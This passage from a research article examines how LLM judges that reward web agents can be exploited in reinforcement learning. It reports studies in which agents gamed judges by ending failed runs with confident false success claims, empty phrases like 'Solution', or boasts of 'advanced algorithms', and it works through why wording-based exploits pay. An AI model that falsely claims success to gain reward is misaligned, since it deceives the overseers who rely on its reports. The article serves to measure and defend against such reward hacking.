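| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 42% | 16% | 0.31 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 57% | 25% | 0.45 |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 71% | 38% | 0.46 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 72% | 41% | 0.36 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 88% | 0.67 |

The best judge by precision may not be the best by reward gap. On GPT-5.2, WebJudge has slightly higher precision than the WebVoyager judge but a clearly smaller gap, because it rejects more successful runs. Which measure matters more depends on the training method. Bai and colleagues' agent learns only from runs that pass, so precision is the share of its training runs that actually succeeded. The gap is more informative for methods such as GRPO, which sample a group of runs for each task and compare each run's reward with the group's average.

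In the invented example, hiding the response raises the gap only from 0.55 to 0.59, because the judge also passes fewer of the runs that succeeded. Precision at a 30% success rate rises more, from 58% to 68%.

The Universal Verifier's 97% precision is uncertain because its false positive rate of 1% was measured on only about 59 failed runs. The true rate could be 5%, which would lower precision to 85%. Its error rates on the Browserbase runs give a precision of 79% and a gap of 0.61. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false positive rate is below 1%, a test needs about 300 failed runs, even if the judge passes none of them.

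Low precision doesn't always ruin training. Logeswaran and colleagues trained one agent only on runs that their judges considered fully successful and another on all the runs, including the failures. The first completed 25.0% of the booking tasks and the second 29.4%. The difference is about five tasks out of 120, so it may be due to chance, but the failed runs did no obvious harm. These agents imitated a fixed collection of runs by larger models, so they couldn't discover what the judge would reward, as an agent can in reinforcement learning.

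### Why errors tied to wording are worse

Suppose two judges each pass 80% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second passes 40% of failed runs that end with a confident message and 10% of other failed runs, and the agent currently ends half of its failed runs with such a message. Both judges would get the same scores on a standard benchmark.

In reinforcement learning, the agent can exploit the second judge. If it succeeds in 30% of its runs, its average reward is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.415. If it learns to claim success confidently at the end of every failed run, the judge's false positive rate rises from 25% to 40% and the average reward rises to 0.52, although the agent completes no more tasks than before. To get the same increase by completing more tasks, it would have to raise its success rate from 30% to 49%. With the judge that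 makes random errors, changing the wording would not increase the average reward.

Wording is also easy for an agent to change. The same phrasing can work on every website, while completing more tasks may require different skills on each. A judge that makes random errors still does harm, because it rewards some failed runs and shrinks the gap between success and failure. But success still earns more than failure on average, and the errors don't favor any particular kind of failure. The paired test can distinguish this judge from one that responds to wording, because hiding the closing message should lower the false positive rate only for the judge that responds to wording.

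Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how an agent finds such weaknesses. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with a judge as the only source of reward. Before training, they listed 14 kinds of empty response that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone bracket and a bare statement that the answer is correct. For each kind, they calculated its exposure:

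exposure = responses per training step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 did that pattern also have the highest false positive rate. In two of the other six, the model first exploited a claim that its "advanced algorithms" had found the right answer. The judge accepted this claim 61% of the time and another pattern 90% of the time, but the model initially produced the claim more often than the other pattern.

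These results suggest that a developer should measure both how often the agent makes false claims and how often the judge passes them. Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune their model to produce the empty responses, because it had produced only 19 in 174,760 attempts. Even without such training, web agents often claim success after failing. If an agent makes 256 runs per training step, 70% of them fail, 60% of the failures end in a false claim, and the judge passes a quarter of those claims, each step rewards about 27 false claims. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the model exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

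That threshold can't be applied directly to web agents because it comes from one small model giving short answers to maths problems. In a web run, a false claim comes after many actions, and training would reinforce those actions too. Some web agents already claim success in nearly every failed run, so training could hardly make the claims more frequent, but it could make them more persuasive.

The test set should include plenty of hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, and a single false pass on a task that the agent almost always fails can have a large effect on training. This is because GRPO gives a reward more weight when it is unusual within its group. If a share *q* of eight attempts passes, each pass gets a weight of √(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)), which is about 2.5 when one attempt passes and 0.5 when six do.

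In training, an agent can also learn wording that raises its score without improving its work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an agent for finding code defects that scored higher by matching the judge's phrasing, while its precision stayed the same. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model in training came to produce only short opening phrases such as "Solution", and its judge kept rewarding them.

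### What training runs have shown so far

The most direct way to test whether deference harms training would be to train the same web agent twice, once with a judge that reads the agent's account of its work and once with a judge that doesn't. *ZeroGUI* made a similar comparison with desktop agents, and the agent whose judge didn't see its responses scored only 1.6 points higher after training.

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared judges while training a small web agent on live websites, changing the judge's model but not its inputs. The judge reads the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the history of actions. With Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, as the judge, the agent earned higher rewards in training than under GPT-4.1 but completed far fewer tasks on Online-Mind2Web, which they call reward hacking. The rewards and success rates alone can't show whether the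 agent learned to write more convincing responses or exploited some other weakness.

They also trained a version of the 8B model to copy GPT-4.1's verdicts. Agents trained with the copy as judge did about as well as agents trained with GPT-4.1, with average success rates of 68.3% and 68.4% over three benchmarks. On 500 new runs, the copy agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. This agreement is not evidence that either judge resists false claims, because GPT-4.1 supplied the reference labels. If both judges believed an agent's false claim, the test would count the copy as correct.

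A judge that passes the test before training may still fail it later, because training changes the runs. In Yang, Wu and colleagues' main experiment, the average run on Online-Mind2Web shortened from 14.0 to 8.9 steps over 80 rounds of training. Andrade and colleagues' judges caught fewer failures in short runs, so a judge might miss more failures as runs shorten, even if the agent's wording stayed the same. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the model exploited one pattern at first, then switched to another that the judge accepted more often.

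The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes keeping judges reliable during long training as an open problem. One method it covers, WebRL, trains the judge on runs from the current version of the agent. Developers can likewise repeat the paired test on new runs during training. A typical training run by Yang, Wu and colleagues needed 43,200 calls to the judge, which cost about $545. Grading 500 runs in five versions each would take 2,500 calls, or about $32 at the same price. Labelling the new runs by hand would probably cost far more.
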